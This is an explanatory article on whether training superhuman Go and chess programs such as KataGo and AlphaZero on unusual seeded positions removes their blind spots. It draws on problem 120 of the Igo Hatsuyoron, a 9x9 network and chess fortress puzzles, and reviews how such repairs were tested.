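# Does training on unusual positions remove the blind spots of superhuman game-playing AI?

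## How self-play programs learn, and what counts as a capability gap

A self-play program learns a board game by playing against itself, given only the rules. Such programs play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person, but they misjudge some positions that a decent amateur handles easily. A capability gap is a kind of position that an otherwise superhuman program plays or judges badly, although weaker players can handle it. Developers have tried to close these gaps by training programs on the troublesome positions, either starting practice games from them or using an opponent built to reach them. How well this can work depends on where a self-play program gets its knowledge.

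### One turn of the training loop

Older chess programs scored positions with features that experts wrote and tuned by hand. Nobody found good enough rules of thumb for Go, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, so the knowledge had to come from data. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented AlphaZero, a single DeepMind method that learned chess, shogi and Go from only their rules.

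AlphaZero stores what it has learned in one neural network, which takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy p gives a probability for each possible move. The value v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end. In Go, where draws are rare, a value of 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning.

Before each move, the program improves on this first estimate with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. Each step of the search follows a path down the tree from the current position, favouring moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, or have seldom been tried. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the path, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. Users of KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, call these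 steps visits and measure search effort by counting them; chess papers usually call them simulations. If 100 visits split 70, 20 and 10 among three moves, the search returns the probabilities π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

The program picks moves from π for both players until the game is over. The rules then supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each position from the game can now serve as a training example with two targets, π for the policy and z for the value. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce the loss

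l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network predicted 0.8 and the player went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, a heavy penalty. The second term is smallest when the policy equals the search probabilities. With π as above and a policy of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), this term is about 1.39, and it falls to 0.80 when the policy matches π. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large, and c sets how strongly it does so.

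The updated network then plays the next games. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better targets to learn from. AlphaZero went through 700,000 updates, each on 4,096 positions. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program of the time, after four hours of training, and it later played 100 games against Stockfish without losing one.

KataGo learns in the same general way, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a paper on defending Go programs against opponents trained to beat them.

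### Why some positions hardly ever enter training

The loss measures errors only on positions from the program's own games. If the policy gives a line of play a tiny probability, the search seldom visits it, the games seldom contain it, and the network gets few corrections there. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy during self-play to encourage exploration. This noise occasionally produces an odd move, but it is much less likely to produce a large, strange shape that takes both players twenty moves to build.

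A second problem is that self-play can reinforce the network's errors, and more games of the same kind may not fix this. Suppose the network rates a doomed group of stones as safe. Both players use that network, so the attacker has no reason to attack the group and the defender has no reason to defend it. The group survives, and the result z appears to confirm the wrong value. The error is corrected only if the search looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, or if one side plays into it by chance.

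KataGo's public training run shows how little of the training data a rare shape can make up. Volunteers have supplied the run's games since November 2020, and by July 2026 KataGo's statistics page listed 95,347,160 training games and 4.74 billion training rows, or about 50 rows a game. A row is roughly one position with its targets. A shape that turns up in one game in 100,000 would appear in about 950 of those games, and in about 1.3 more each week at the latest pace of some 133,000 games a week. If it stayed on the board for ten recorded positions each time, it would account for about two rows in every million.

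Even this overstates the exposure at any given moment, because KataGo trains only on a sliding window of recent rows. By the default formula that Tseng and colleagues give, the window for a run of this length holds about 93 million rows, or twelve weeks of play at the July pace. About sixteen games in that window would contain the shape.

If one game in every thousand started from the shape instead, the weekly count would rise from 1.3 to more than 130. That increase is the appeal of a seeded start, a self-play game that begins from a chosen position rather than the normal opening position.

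A position can be rare without exposing a capability gap. Almost every middle-game position in Go is new to the program, but it plays most of them well because they resemble positions from its training. It is more likely to fail in out-of-distribution positions, which are unlike those in its training, and especially in positions that look familiar but work differently.

### The rules of Go that matter here

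In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and removes its stones. A chain with one liberty left is in atari.

An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group of stones encloses. An opponent's stone placed in a one-point eye would have no liberties, so the opponent can play there only if the move captures something. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, or "alive", because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group that cannot make two eyes is normally dead unless it first captures the stones around it, and which side wins that race usually depends on how many liberties each has.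 The same rules apply to the ring-shaped groups that superhuman Go programs misjudge.

A ko is a shape in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever. The basic ko rule forbids recapturing immediately. Superko is broader and forbids returning to any earlier state of the board. Positional superko compares only the stones, while situational superko also considers whose turn it is. At the end of the game, White receives komi, a fixed number of points that compensates for Black moving first. Komi is commonly 6.5 or 7.5, and the half point prevents a tie.

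### How strong "superhuman" is

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, or 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400. More search raises the rating, and KataGo's developers estimate that each doubling of speed may add 150 to 250 Elo. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits a move for a KataGo network from December 2023.

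A match in July 2026 helps to show how far KataGo is ahead of the best human players. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, beat it by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap, which let him start with two stones on the board. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and Shin had five hours a game, as Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported, and Shin started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead. KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), which describes how Shin chose a large opening sequence in the second game to shrink the open part of the board and protect his lead. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the last by 11.5, so KataGo had recovered at least 12 points in the second game and about 7 in the third. It had won the first game despite the handicap. Three games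 are a small sample, but they suggest that two stones and much more time bring the best human roughly level with KataGo. Lee Se-dol, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, recalled in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he had lost to AI even with two stones. The reports of Shin's match describe him protecting a head start, which is not evidence of a blind spot. A blind spot would be a type of position that KataGo misjudged and that Shin judged correctly and could steer into again.

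### Average results and the worst case

Match scores and Elo ratings measure a program's average-case strength, meaning how well it does against ordinary opponents in the positions that normally arise, so they can miss a serious flaw. Suppose a program loses every game in which a certain shape appears, and the shape appears in one game in 100,000. Between equal players, the flaw lowers the program's rating by less than a hundredth of an Elo point, but an opponent who can build the shape in every game will always win. KataGo's own rating games are especially unlikely to expose such a flaw because they are played between KataGo networks, and networks that learned from much the same games can share the same flaw.

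Worst-case strength is what remains against the most damaging opponent possible. Exploitability measures the shortfall. Write u(A, B) for the average result of program A against opponent B, with wins as +1 and losses as −1, and let V be the result when both sides play perfectly. Then

exploitability of A = V − (the lowest u(A, B) that any opponent B can reach)

If the players swap colours from game to game, V is 0, and exploitability ranges from 0 for a perfect player to 1 for a player that some opponent can beat every time. In full-sized Go nobody can compute the lowest result, because nobody knows the best opponent. Researchers instead train an adversary, a program built to beat one particular victim. If the adversary wins 90% of its games, the victim averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so its exploitability is at least 0.8. A stronger adversary may exist, so the true figure may be higher, and a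 failed attack proves little. Researchers can measure the distance from perfect play directly only in small games, where an oracle (an exact solver) gives the true value of every position.

A program has a capability gap when it misjudges a position that a weaker player gets right. This is narrower than exploitability, since any imperfect program can be exploited in principle, and losing to a stronger program doesn't reveal a gap. The definition covers the ring-shaped groups in Go and chess puzzles that people solve but engines misread. The amount of search also matters, because a mistake in the bare network may disappear after a few hundred visits.

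### Testing a repair

A developer who claims to have fixed a gap may mean any of several things. Four tests separate them:

1. The program handles the positions it trained on. Memorisation can be enough to pass.
2. It handles unseen positions of the same kind, for example with the critical shape larger, in another part of the board or among different neighbours. Passing requires the network to have learned something general about the shape.
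3. It withstands a fresh attack. Researchers freeze the repaired program and train a new adversary against it. A fixed attack, one the program has already trained against, shows only whether the old route to victory is closed.
4. It keeps its ordinary strength in normal games, at the same amount of search as before.

A program can pass the first and last of these tests and still have almost the whole capability gap. The fresh attack is the hardest test to pass. It needs a standard for how bad a failure is, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could beat any imperfect program. Tseng and colleagues propose three criteria for judging how bad a failure is.

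Human robustness means that no opponent can lead the program into a losing blunder that a human would avoid. In the formal definition, an all-knowing observer hands some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome. The observer chooses which decisions to hand over because the person would otherwise need to foresee the program's mistakes. The word "intentionally" excludes bad habits that help by luck. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can accidentally spoil an attack.

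Training-compute robustness is the least computation an attacker needs to train an adversary with a given win rate, provided the adversary uses no more computation per move than the victim. Experiments can only give an upper bound on this number, since someone may later find an attack that needs less computation. For a 50% win rate, the computation used to train the victim is also an upper bound, because a copy of the victim wins half its games against the original. The attacker in these experiments may query the victim's network freely but may not read its parameters. An attacker who could read them could copy the victim and reach a 50% win rate without any training.

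The paper more tentatively proposes inference-compute robustness, the rate at which the victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim gets more visits. For comparison, the researchers also give the victim increasing visits against a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed. If extra search helps far less against the adversary than against the copy, the program is poor at correcting its mistake by looking further ahead. One likely reason is that the program assigns the same wrong values to positions at the far end of its search as to the position on the board.

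## Training KataGo on one famous Go problem

In 2019, David Wu, who created KataGo, ran an early experiment with seeded starts. He trained the program for a week on a single Go problem more than 300 years old and described the method on the blog of Jane Street, a trading firm that supported the project.

The problem is number 120 in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection that the Go master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled in 1713 for his best students. It fills the whole board, with 70 black and 71 white stones and Black to play. The original states no goal, so solvers look for the best score that each side can force. The main feature is a hanezeki, a rare shape in which a long black chain is in atari but White must wait to capture it, because capturing at the wrong moment loses a larger race between other groups. A single liberty can decide that race, and some early choices matter a hundred moves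 later.

As far as Wu knew, every earlier program almost completely failed to understand the position. In an ordinary game, a chain that size in atari is as good as captured. Thomas Redecker, an amateur who has studied the problem for many years, runs the website Igo Hatsuyôron 120. *Artificial Intelligence and Igo Hatsuyōron 120* (2019), a page on that site, lists three obstacles. First, networks of this design handle large capturing races poorly. Second, their training has probably never included such a large hanezeki. Third, they cannot learn during a game, so even if the search reads one variation correctly, the network evaluates the next without using that result. Wu expected that training on the problem would remove the second obstacle and make the third irrelevant.

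The problem only loosely fits the definition of a capability gap, because people find it hard too. The professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and his study group spent 1,000 hours on it, and Redecker and two other amateurs spent many more. But through this study they had found many of the key moves, while programs that would easily beat them in a normal game played the position badly.

### The recipe

Wu started from his strongest network of June 2019, which roughly matched ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. For a week, 28 GPUs ran much the same self-play loop as before, but most games no longer began on an empty board:

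- About 30% were ordinary games, which Wu kept so that the network would stay good at normal Go.
- About 12% began from the problem's initial position.
- About 58% began from later positions in known variations of the problem.

Wu first tried an even split between ordinary games and games based on the problem. He then raised the problem's share, partly because its games start on a crowded board, so each one yields fewer training positions.

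The variations came from Redecker's website, which supplied more than 18,000 positions, and from lines that KataGo preferred in the first few days. Variations branch as they go on, so drawing positions uniformly would have given mostly ones with almost nothing left to play. Wu weighted the draw to make each move number about equally likely.

Each seed was only an arrangement of stones, without a best move or an evaluation. The training targets still came from KataGo's own search and the results of its own games.

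Wu also adjusted komi, because self-play normally rewards winning by any margin, while the goal in this problem is the best score. If Black is safely three points ahead, a one-point mistake doesn't change the winner, so it doesn't affect the result z. Wu therefore set komi in each starting position to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, plus a little random noise, so that a single point could decide the winner.

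Two smaller changes sped up learning. Wu roughly halved the window of recent games used for training, so that data from the problem filled it sooner. He also gave extra weight to positions where the search results differed greatly from the network's policy.

### What a week of training produced

Wu followed the training by looking at the moves KataGo suggested, so his account of the order in which it learned is anecdotal. In the first day or two, the network learned how the hanezeki works and what a player loses by capturing the chain. It took longer to learn the left side of the board, where Black can kill a white group by playing stones inside its eye space.

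In the middle of the week, KataGo wrongly rated one complicated capturing race as a huge win for Black. As White, it began to avoid the hanezeki altogether, often losing by five to ten points instead. Later it found the white move that refutes Black's plan and returned to the main line. In ordinary self-play, an error like this could last much longer, because White would keep avoiding the positions that could expose it. Here, more than half the games began partway through a variation, where White could not always avoid the race. That probably helped, but Wu did not compare this with a run in which every game began from the initial position. He left open how well such a program would do and whether it would explore enough to avoid getting stuck.

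The guzumi, a clumsy-looking black move in the upper right that Redecker had found earlier, was one of the last moves to appear. Wu noticed KataGo suggesting it strongly only in the last two days or so. The move is worth just a few points, and until then the network had been misjudging fights worth far more. The move was not labeled for KataGo, but Redecker's variations included it, so some practice games probably began after Black had played it, and the network could learn that those positions were good for Black.

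The program also found moves that the human analysis had missed. In the best human line, Black won by three points. *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (Redecker, posting as Cassandra, 2019) reports that an unexpected atari by White on the left side cut this margin to one point. With two further white moves, KataGo had White winning by two points, or at least by one. The margin was uncertain because KataGo used area scoring, which counts stones as well as territory, while the Japanese rules count territory and prisoners, and the two can differ by a point.

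KataGo still made errors after this training. In a few lines, its evaluation was far from the one it reached after playing the line out. In others, it needed at least tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move, hundreds of times the 64 visits at which a later KataGo network plays ordinary Go at a superhuman level. Wu called the run "fairly informal and exploratory". He did it once, with no control group and most settings borrowed from the previous run, so it shows that seeding can work on a very hard position but not which parts of the method mattered.

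### What later analysis changed

Redecker's group kept looking for mistakes and found them. Joachim Meinhardt, another of the three amateurs, worked out a line ending in a triple ko, an endless cycle of captures that leaves the game without a result. The 2019 network did not avoid it. A retrained network from December 2020 still failed to avoid the triple ko when Black delayed the guzumi, so the group added that position to the training. By July 2021, a further version handled it better, according to the website's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021).

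According to the same page, Redecker noticed that the players could reach one cut in the upper left by a different order of moves, which KataGo had hardly practised. When he had the network play itself from there, about half the games contained mistakes, and more search did not reliably reduce them. After the group added these games to the training material, the network played the line far better, though still not perfectly. A small change to a problem on which the network had trained for months was therefore enough to bring back serious errors.

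The group's 2019 solution, built on KataGo's suggestions, contained a subtler error, a line one point worse for White than the best one under Japanese rules. *New Story Line 2022* (2022) traces the mistake to area scoring, under which the two lines came out equal and KataGo chose the safer one. Under Japanese scoring, the riskier line, which involves a difficult ko fight, gives White an extra point. Human analysts also misjudged the timing of the guzumi. They had corrected the 2019 network for playing it too late, but later found that Black could wait a few moves longer than they had thought.

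*KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* describes a much longer run than Wu's. Karl Defontaines, who posts as Friday9i, trained a larger network for 11 months on two consumer graphics cards. Redecker tested each new version, found positions it got wrong and sent them back as new starting points. After the network learned those positions, Redecker found more that it got wrong.

In February 2022 this training produced a main line of 205 moves in which White wins by one point. The margin is two points if White captured a black stone before the problem began, which is one explanation for White's extra stone. KataGo settled on the line in under four months, and the line did not change in seven more months of training, despite several attempts to make the program explore alternatives. Igo Hatsuyôron 120 calls the problem "potentially" solved, because everyone may still have missed a crucial move.

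Redecker has since trained his own networks by a different method, and *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) reports that they agree with Defontaines's on the best result. This supports the verdict, but the networks are not independent, because Redecker used games against Defontaines's network to find mistakes in his own. They also still disagree about individual moves. *News From the Main Semeai World* (2026) describes a white move that Redecker's newer network favours but Defontaines's rates as clearly good for Black, probably because the older network has trained less on that variation. Even after years of training, how well each network judges the problem depends on which variations it has trained on.

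### Hints and the 2020 networks

Even when a training game starts from a seeded position, the search may never try the key move if the policy rates it as very unlikely. The search probabilities π then assign the move zero, and training on them leads the network to keep rating it as unlikely.

KataGo's developers added a remedy they call a hint position, which pairs a starting position with a move that may be unexpectedly good. The program always gives that move extra noise and a deeper search. If the search finds that the move works, π shifts towards it and the policy learns to suggest it. If the move still looks bad, the search can turn to other moves. A hint can still fail when the network also misjudges the positions that follow the move.

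Defontaines used hints in his work on problem 120. Redecker could not get them to work in his own training, so he turned to matches between the two networks.

Wu tried outside positions more broadly near the end of KataGo's third major run, which lasted from December 2019 to June 2020. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, 5% to 10% of the training material came from human games and other outside sources, which supplied starting positions or hints. KataGo still played all the games itself.

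One target was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a corner opening with an enormous number of complicated variations. The release note says only that the new networks would "hopefully" understand it significantly better. Wu later went through some of its surprising tactics in a forum post, *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021), and wrote that a few lines can be outright blind spots for programs without special training on them. He did not guarantee that the analysis was correct or give error rates from before and after the training.

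The developers also warned in the release note that the networks might be slightly weaker than their predecessors in pure self-play, perhaps because they had to "spend effort" on shapes that seldom arise when KataGo plays itself. The run used no outside data for its first 117 days. Over the next four weeks, with outside data, the main network's rating barely changed in KataGo's records, going from 1687 to 1690 Elo at 1,200 visits. It had gained 74 Elo in the previous three weeks, so the outside positions may have slowed progress, or the network may have been levelling off anyway. The rating then jumped to 1919, which the developers attribute to a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the network at each update).

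Ratings from games between KataGo networks would barely reflect better play in rare positions. The developers hoped for better results against other opponents, but said this "remains to be tested".

Seeding later became a regular part of KataGo's development. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the main training run has included positions with ring-shaped groups since December 2022. Players still collect positions that KataGo misreads so that it can train on them, according to an account in Lantz's *go lives*.

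### A network for 9x9 boards

In 2023 Wu used seeded starts to improve KataGo's play on the small 9x9 board in general. He wanted to build a 9x9 opening book, a guide to the best early moves. He recalled in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the standard network was not good enough because it kept changing its evaluations and finding refutations of its own play.

Wu trained a standard network for several more months on three personal GPUs, almost entirely on 9x9 games. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* lists many sources of starting positions, including the variations from the failed opening book, blind spots that people had identified by hand, games by top programs and by human players, and games in which one copy of KataGo had far more computing power than the other. Wu also used positions from games that KataGo had won or lost against other versions of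 itself, but left out draws so that the network would learn more from decisive positions.

In some fast tests on 9x9 boards, the new network rated as much as 200 Elo above the standard ones. The games began from a varied set of openings, and Wu warned that the figure depends heavily on which openings he chose and how much search each side gets. The network also produced the finished opening book, although Wu says that many of its lines still have questionable evaluations. In some side variations, the book gives one player about a 70% chance of winning. Each of those positions has a definite result under perfect play, so the 70% reflects the network's uncertainty.

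The network improved on small boards but got worse on the full 19x19 board, where its evaluations became less accurate and it seemed to have forgotten important opening sequences. Wu expected it had also got worse at large fights. The 9x9 training had included only a tiny number of games on other board sizes, and none on 19x19, so the 30% of ordinary games in the 2019 recipe seems sensible. Even on 9x9, Wu thought the new network probably had blind spots of its own and would play a small share of variations worse than the standard networks.

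### How the networks did on the four tests

| Test | Problem 120 | 2020 networks | 9x9 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained positions | Mostly good, with some large errors | No published error rates | Much better, with some doubtful evaluations |
| Unseen positions of the same kind | Serious errors after a change in move order | No published results | Stronger from varied openings, which may overlap with the training |
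| Fresh attack | People kept finding errors, but nobody reported training an adversary | No published results | No published results |
| Ordinary strength | No published rating | About the same | Higher on 9x9, lower on 19x19 |

Redecker's change in move order stayed within problem 120. The most useful missing test would compare the specialised network with the one Wu started from on a different hanezeki, or on another whole-board race with unfamiliar shapes. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the training taught KataGo something general about long chains in atari or only about one position. Wu asked whether there was a more general way to fix these weaknesses that took less computation than full-scale training on each problem.

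Redecker's search for mistakes is the closest thing here to a fresh attack. It was slow and relied on people who knew the problem extremely well, yet it found errors in one retrained network after another. An automated adversary could search far more games, but it might win by exploiting an unrelated weakness. To test this fix, its games would have to start from the problem too.

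## Training AlphaZero on chess positions that fool engines

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) started AlphaZero's self-play games from puzzles that strong chess programs get wrong, then tested AlphaZero on similar puzzles it had not practised. This kind of test was missing for problem 120.

### Fortresses and the Penrose position

Many of the puzzles are fortresses, positions in which one side has more material, often far more, but cannot break through a correct defence, so the game is a draw. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) discusses a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai. Hazai was losing and left his queen where a white knight could take it. Petrosian took it, and after a few pawn moves White had a queen against a bishop but no way to break through. The engines of 2012 all took the queen too, although White had a slow plan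 that wins.

A traditional engine looks many moves ahead, scores the position at the end of each line, and works backward from those scores to evaluate the current position. Material weighs heavily in the score. In a fortress, the extra queen is still there at the end of every line, so the engine reports a large advantage however deep it looks. In the sealed position from Petrosian's game, Rybka, a leading engine of the time, put the lead between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. In a truly winning position, the score tends to rise with depth as the win gets closer. Guid and Bratko therefore proposed treating a high score that stops rising as a sign of a fortress. They tested two engines on 12 fortresses, and the scores leveled off in all of them.

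Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, had suggested much the same idea to a colleague years earlier, but as far as he knew, nobody had built it. He told Friedel (2017), in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, that programmers were either lazy or uninterested in something "so unlikely to happen".

The best-known puzzle in the experiment comes from the mathematician Roger Penrose, who published it in 2017 as part of an argument that human understanding differs from computation. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but the pawns wall in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by moving the king on light squares, as long as White never captures a rook or advances the pawn that helps hold the wall.

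According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), the engine Fritz 13 evaluated Black as 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini 5 put the lead at 24.91 pawns after searching 34 half-moves deep. The draw becomes certain only through the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. That can be 100 half-moves away, and three free bishops create an enormous number of possible move sequences before then. When ChessBase removed two of the bishops, Fritz found the draw in seconds.

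The engines misjudge this position, but ChessBase expected them to draw it, since White only has to avoid silly moves. Friedel gives a study in which the same kind of error loses the game. White is far behind and can draw only by giving up a bishop and then locking the board with a series of pawn checks, but engines choose another move.

### Practice games from the puzzles

Zahavy and colleagues collected both kinds of puzzle. Their Penrose set has 53 positions and tests judgement. The program searches, then values the position from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0.5 for a draw. An answer within 0.25 of the true value counts as correct. The set contains Penrose's position, a similar puzzle of his, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. Their Challenge set has 15 puzzles, including Friedel's bishop sacrifice, and tests play, so the program must find the right move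 at every step.

The Challenge set fits the definition of a capability gap less well. The researchers say that people can solve most of the puzzles, but in their notes they describe one solution as difficult to reconstruct, even for someone who has solved the puzzle before.

AlphaZero normally receives the current position and the ones before it, but a puzzle has no earlier positions. To keep this from causing failures, the researchers randomly deleted some of the history during training. AlphaZero still solved almost none of the puzzles, even with a million simulations per position, 2,500 times as many as it used for each move in training.

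The researchers then let AlphaZero start self-play games from the puzzles. As in Wu's work on problem 120, they didn't give the program the solutions. The first two rows of the table show the effect. In the last three rows, they added further changes, keeping the earlier ones each time.

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% (2 of 17) | 3.64% (about 2 of 53) |
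| Self-play from the puzzles | 76.47% (13 of 17) | 96.23% (51 of 53) |
| + intermediate positions | 88.23% (15 of 17) | 96.23% (51 of 53) |
| + more random choice of moves | 94.11% (16 of 17) | 96.23% (51 of 53) |
| + altered half-move clock | 94.11% (16 of 17) | 100% (53 of 53) |

The counts are reconstructed from the percentages and do not exactly match the descriptions of the sets. Every Challenge figure fits 17 items, although the paper lists 15 puzzles. Some puzzles have several lines of play, so two of them may have been counted twice. The baseline of 3.64% fits 2 of 55 better than 2 of 53. Neither discrepancy matters much compared with the jump from two solved puzzles to 51, but the Challenge set is so small that one puzzle changes its score by about six percentage points.

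The program's evaluations changed along with its scores. In Penrose's original position, the ordinary network rated White as winning before a search and losing after it. Both ratings are wrong, and counting material would not produce the first mistake. The network had learned nothing reliable about such boards. After practice, both the network and the search rated the correct king moves as draws and the other moves as losses.

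All these runs used the researchers' "fast" configuration, which trains on batches of 1,024 positions instead of 4,096, takes less than a day instead of a week, and produces a considerably weaker player. A fully trained AlphaZero might have started from a higher baseline, so the table probably overstates how much a top program would gain. The paper's matches tested a different program, so they don't show whether puzzle practice weakened AlphaZero in normal games.

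### Puzzles kept out of training

High scores on practised positions could come from memorisation. To check, the researchers first split the Penrose set at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. AlphaZero got 88.24% of the unseen positions right, which is consistent with 15 out of 17.

The researchers then made the test harder by training AlphaZero on variations of one Penrose puzzle and testing it on variations of the other. Its score fell to 11.76%.

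The paper's appendix lists the positions. The first family has 12 positions. In its basic form, pawns trap a black knight and two black bishops in a corner, leaving one bishop free. The second family has 17 positions built on Penrose's original puzzle, with the trapped queen and rooks. The second test must have used this family, because a score of 11.76% corresponds to 2 of 17. In both families, a chess player would ignore the extra pieces because they cannot get out.

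In the random split, by contrast, most test positions were very similar to positions in the training part, often differing by a single bishop or rook, so AlphaZero could do well by learning each family of similar positions separately.

The 88.24% is even less impressive because 46 of the 53 positions are draws, according to the solutions in the appendix. A program that answered "draw" every time would score 87% on the whole set, and would typically get 14 or 15 right in a random sample of 17. The random split alone therefore can't show whether AlphaZero had learned to recognise a blockade or only that strange boards tend to be drawn. It did learn more than that on the positions it had practised, since it got 51 of 53 right and so must have judged at least five of the seven won or lost positions correctly.

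The same check makes AlphaZero's failure to generalize from the first family to the second look worse. In the second family, 15 of the 17 positions are draws, so always answering "draw" would have scored 88.24%, but AlphaZero got only two right. Training on the first family had not taught it even the crude rule that a blocked board is usually a draw.

The difference between 15 and 2 out of 17 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two tests differed in the number and variety of training positions, as well as in how similar the training and test positions were. The random split left perhaps 36 positions for training, from many families, while the harder test left 12 from one family. AlphaZero might have done better on the second Penrose puzzle after training on ten different kinds of fortress. The experiment also covered only one pair of families, training on one and testing on the other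 but not the reverse.

### Failures to explore and failures to generalise

A program fails to generalise when what it learned from other positions leads it to the wrong answer in a new one. It fails to explore when it trains on a position but does not try the right moves often enough to learn that they work. Both failures leave the puzzle unsolved, but they need different remedies.

When AlphaZero starts its training games from a puzzle, it practises on the same position it will be tested on, so it does not need to generalise. The large gains from this training suggest that poor generalisation was the main problem. Four puzzles in the Challenge set and two in the Penrose set remained unsolved. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that poor exploration was the cause, since one wrong move in a long solution can spoil the result and hide the value of the moves before it. They made three changes to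 test this.

The researchers first added intermediate positions from the Challenge puzzles as starting points for training. AlphaZero could then learn that a position after the first sacrifice was good, even if it never played the sacrifice itself. When a search from the original puzzle reached that position, it would rate the sacrifice more highly. Redecker's variations probably helped KataGo with the guzumi in the same way. The Challenge score rose from 13 to 15, although starting points along a solution give away part of the answer.

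Next, they made AlphaZero choose its moves more randomly. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, AlphaZero normally samples each move in proportion to its search visits, and after that it always plays the most visited move. With wider sampling, it solved one more Challenge puzzle.

The last change altered the half-move clock, the part of AlphaZero's input that tracks progress towards the fifty-move draw. A game that starts with a high count can end in a draw after a few moves without a capture or pawn move, which probably makes it easier to learn that a blocked position is drawn. AlphaZero then got the two remaining Penrose positions right, but one Challenge puzzle stayed unsolved.

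These gains fit the exploration hypothesis, but each amounts to one or two more puzzles solved, and training the same program again could easily change the result by that much. The researchers added each change on top of the earlier ones, so the table also doesn't show what the second or third would have done alone.

Other engines show the same two failures. In a 2021 study described by Zahavy and colleagues, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program inspired by AlphaZero, on fortresses. In many cases Leela missed the solution because it had not explored it enough. In others it played the right move but misjudged the position. A traditional engine can also neglect a move. Guid and Bratko gave Rybka a position in which White wins by sacrificing two pawns. Under its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at a depth of 30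 half-moves. When Guid and Bratko made the engine calculate an exact score for every legal move, it preferred the sacrifice from a depth of 17.

### Whether any of the puzzles is out of reach in principle

Penrose has argued that human insight is not entirely algorithmic. Zahavy and colleagues reply that the difficulties in solving these positions are familiar problems of exploration and generalisation, and that there is "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in solving them.

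The data support this for the positions in their sets. Chess is finite, so an exhaustive calculation could in principle settle any position. The experiment shows that, in practice, even a briefly trained AlphaZero can learn the answers to nearly all the positions in these sets by trial and error, without a human explaining what a fortress is.

The paper also suggests that AlphaZero can solve "almost any puzzle" by practising from it. This claim generalises from about 70 puzzles to all of chess, and it assumes that somebody has already found the difficult position and has time to train on it, neither of which is true during a game. A person who understands why the trapped pieces in one puzzle are useless can apply the idea to the next, but AlphaZero's score of 2 out of 17 is evidence that it had not learned the idea in a form it could reuse. The paper concludes that a gap between human and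 machine thinking remains.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks this is typical of reinforcement learning. In Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* (2023), he said that a program usually learns to solve the particular problem it trains on and does not generalise, "almost regardless of the method". The difference in results between the Penrose families fits his view, but the program also succeeded on unseen variations within a family, which suggests that a "particular problem" should include positions similar to those in training.

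### A team of players with different styles

Zahavy and colleagues also tried a remedy that kept the puzzles out of training altogether. They trained a team of ten players, hoping that a position unlike anything in one player's games would resemble something in another's. All ten share one network, which receives the player's identity as an extra input. Player 0 tries only to win. The other nine also earn a bonus for playing differently from their teammates, so that the reward r for player i is

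r = λ r_game + (1 − λ) r_div

r_div = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here r_game is the ordinary reward for winning, and λ sets its weight. The vector φ describes the current board, ψᵢ is the average board in player i's games (roughly, how often each piece stands on each square), and ψⱼ is the same average for the teammate most like player i. When d, the distance between the two averages, is smaller than the target ℓ, player i gets a bonus for reaching boards more typical of its own games than of its teammate's. The bonus disappears at d = ℓ, and beyond that it reverses and draws the players back together. This keeps them from becoming different just by playing badly.

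The players did develop different habits, castling at different times, arranging their pawns differently and choosing different moves in common openings. The researchers also tried six schemes for deciding which teammates played each other, but none was clearly better than the rest.

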